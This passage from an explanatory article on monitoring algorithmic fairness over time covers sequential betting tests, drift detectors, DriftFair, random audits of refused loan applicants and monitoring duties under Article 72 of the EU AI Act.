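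A long fair period can delay the alarm, because the algorithm adjusts its stake more slowly the more data it has seen. The proof gives the detection time only up to a constant factor, so it does not rule out a delay that grows with the length of the fair period. A lender could restart the test every year, but it would then have a false-alarm risk of up to 5% each year unless it divided the 5% among the years.

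A lender also needs to allow for a small gap. Thresholds fitted on 200 repayers almost never equalize TPR exactly in the population, so a test of exact equality will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has shifted. Chugg and colleagues therefore let the auditor set a tolerance ε. The auditor plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, subtracts ε from the difference in every round, and raises an alarm if either wealth reaches 40. The expected time to an alarm then depends on Δ − ε. With a tolerance of two points, detecting a five-point gap takes nearly three times as many cases as with no tolerance.

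Experiments on credit default, census and health insurance data compared the betting method with permutation tests run on successive batches. Without any adjustment for repeated testing, the permutation tests raised far too many false alarms. With a significance level that halved after each test, they were usually slower than betting to detect unfairness. In one experiment, which switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, even the adjusted permutation tests exceeded their intended false-alarm rate in some runs, while betting stayed within its limit. Permutation tests assume that the order of the data does not matter, and the switch broke that assumption.

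These results are weak evidence about slow changes in a population, since that shift came from a sudden change of model. The gap may also have been very large, but its size is unclear because Chugg and colleagues report it as about 1.1, and two rates cannot differ by more than 1.

### What a monitor has to assume

Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of software while it runs, have also studied this problem. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees for a monitor that reports an interval for the gap. Under a pointwise guarantee of 95%, each month's interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap, so over enough months some intervals will almost certainly miss it. Under a uniform guarantee, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true gap. An organisation that acts on any single alarm needs a uniform guarantee.

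They also show that no monitor can predict the long-run rate without assumptions about how the process changes. Their counterexample is a coin that lands tails every time until some unknown moment and heads every time afterwards. While it is still landing tails, nobody can tell whether it will ever switch. Similarly, a lender can calculate its acceptance rates so far, but to predict next year's rates it has to assume something about how the process will change.

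Averages over all past applicants also react slowly. Suppose the lender has treated 10,000 applicants from each group equally, and a ten-point gap then opens for the next 1,000 from each group. The cumulative gap is only 0.9 points. A monitor that uses only the latest 1,000 from each group shows the full ten points, but with a margin of error of about four.

Some monitors assume more about the process to get a more informative result. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) models the cases as a Markov chain, in which the next case may depend on the present one, instead of as independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) gives confidence intervals while the population's features keep changing, but the width of the intervals depends on the formula that links those features to people's well-being.

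### Drift alarms and fairness alarms

Many organisations already run software that compares new data with old and warns of drift, but it is a poor substitute for a fairness test. One common detector is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shares of two samples that fall below each possible value. With 100,000 applicants in each period, it raises an alarm at the 5% significance level if those shares differ by 0.6 percentage points at any value. That difference may be far from any decision threshold, or the same in both groups.

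The same test can miss a serious loss of fairness. With 1,000 applicants in each period, the overall acceptance rate must change by six points for the test to detect it. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants and its acceptance rate falls by ten points, the overall rate changes by only one point. A concept shift that leaves the features unchanged will not trigger the test at all. Even a correct measurement of drift reveals little about fairness, since in the comparison by Deho and colleagues the size of the drift did not predict the size or direction of the gap.

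An expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator recommends using distances between distributions to detect changes in features or prevalence, and performance measures, such as sensitivity, to detect concept shift (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*). The group adds that a fall in performance does not identify its cause. In one of its examples, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI system recalled for further tests. A hospital could have seen the increase in its recall rates within days, without waiting for diagnoses.

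Alarms about performance also need investigation. Davis, Walsh and Matheny followed a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In a typical month of its first year, the model flagged 19 patients for every true case it found. After February 2021 it flagged 136, so PPV fell from 5.3% to 0.7%. The hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among patients of the original kind, it still flagged 22 for every true case.

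The hospital had planned that change, so it could have prepared for it. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) recommend that hospitals review upcoming software updates and new guidelines as well as monitor their data. They warn that data-driven monitoring can prompt updates for changes that are statistically significant but clinically unimportant. An update can also widen a gap, as recalibrating the surgical models for the whole population sometimes did.

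Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, try to separate harmful drift from harmless drift. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Mark each of the model's predictions on old data as correct or as a particular kind of error.
2. Fit a decision tree to find regions of the data where errors are common, and select those that involve a sensitive attribute such as sex or race.
3. Compare the share of new cases in these regions with the old share, and compare the fairness measures too. Call the drift harmful if the share rises or fairness falls by more than a set margin.
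4. If the drift is harmful, add synthetic cases for the affected regions and retrain the model.

Comparing shares requires no outcomes, so it can give an early warning. But it covers only regions where the old model made mistakes, and it assumes covariate shift. It can also flag a pure demographic shift as harmful. If more women apply, a region defined by being female grows, even though each group's error rates have not changed. The model's errors would then harm more people, which may be a good reason to act, but the gap between the groups would be the same.

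The evidence for the method is weak. Hulcelle and colleagues trained models of home ownership in California and applied them to other states. An ordinary model already scored 0.988 on equality of opportunity between the sexes, where higher is better, so there was almost nothing to repair. A model trained with fairness objectives scored 0.989, and 0.990 after retraining. On COMPAS, the changes were not statistically significant. The study also did not measure how often the detector raised a false alarm or missed a real loss of fairness, which a lender would need to know before relying on it.

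A lender committed to demographic parity doesn't need any of these proxies, because it can test the gap in acceptance rates directly. If the lender is committed to equalized odds instead, a change in one group's scores is a reason to collect outcomes sooner.

### Random audits of refused and unflagged cases

To measure TPR, the lender can lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it would normally refuse 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from group B, and 450 of those 5,000 would repay. If it lends to a random 5% of the 5,000, it makes 250 extra loans, and about 22 borrowers repay. Each of them represents 20 people who would repay but would normally be refused, so the lender can estimate the group's TPR without selection bias.

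About 228 of the extra loans default, which costs the lender money and damages the borrowers' credit records. The estimate still has a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the lender knew every outcome, because it depends heavily on those 22 people.

The lender could reduce the losses by auditing more applicants just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores. The audit remains valid if every applicant has some chance of selection and the lender records that chance and uses it to weight the results. The lender could also make smaller audit loans, but people may repay small loans more reliably than full-sized ones.

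Chugg and colleagues extend their betting test to data collected with known, unequal probabilities. The test weights each case by how under-represented it is, and their bound on the detection time grows with the square of the largest weight. With a largest weight of 20, the bound is at least 400 times as long as with equal weights. This is a worst case. In their insurance experiment, which sampled people at different rates by region, detection was slower than with uniform sampling but still faster than with permutation tests. The weights also depend on the make-up of the population of interest. A lender does not know exactly which refused applicants would have repaid, so it would need a version of the test that uses estimates and a limit on their error, which is even slower.

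In a welfare office, an audit means examining people whom the model did not flag. If 5% of them deserved investigation, officials would have to examine about 20 files to find one such case. Home visits would heavily burden people who had done nothing wrong. A paper review with no consequences for the applicant, like the one Amsterdam held for flagged applications before its pilot, would be far less intrusive but might miss more cases.

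A hospital has the opposite problem, because helping the patients it flags changes their outcomes. Davis, Walsh and Matheny list this biased feedback as an unsolved problem in monitoring, along with whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to stop using a tool.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require such monitoring for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring and welfare decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. They must also write a monitoring plan, and the Commission is to publish guidance on this by 2 September 2027. The article sets no fairness measure, tolerance or sample size. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed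 the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but officials explained in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect until systems count as high-risk. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards.
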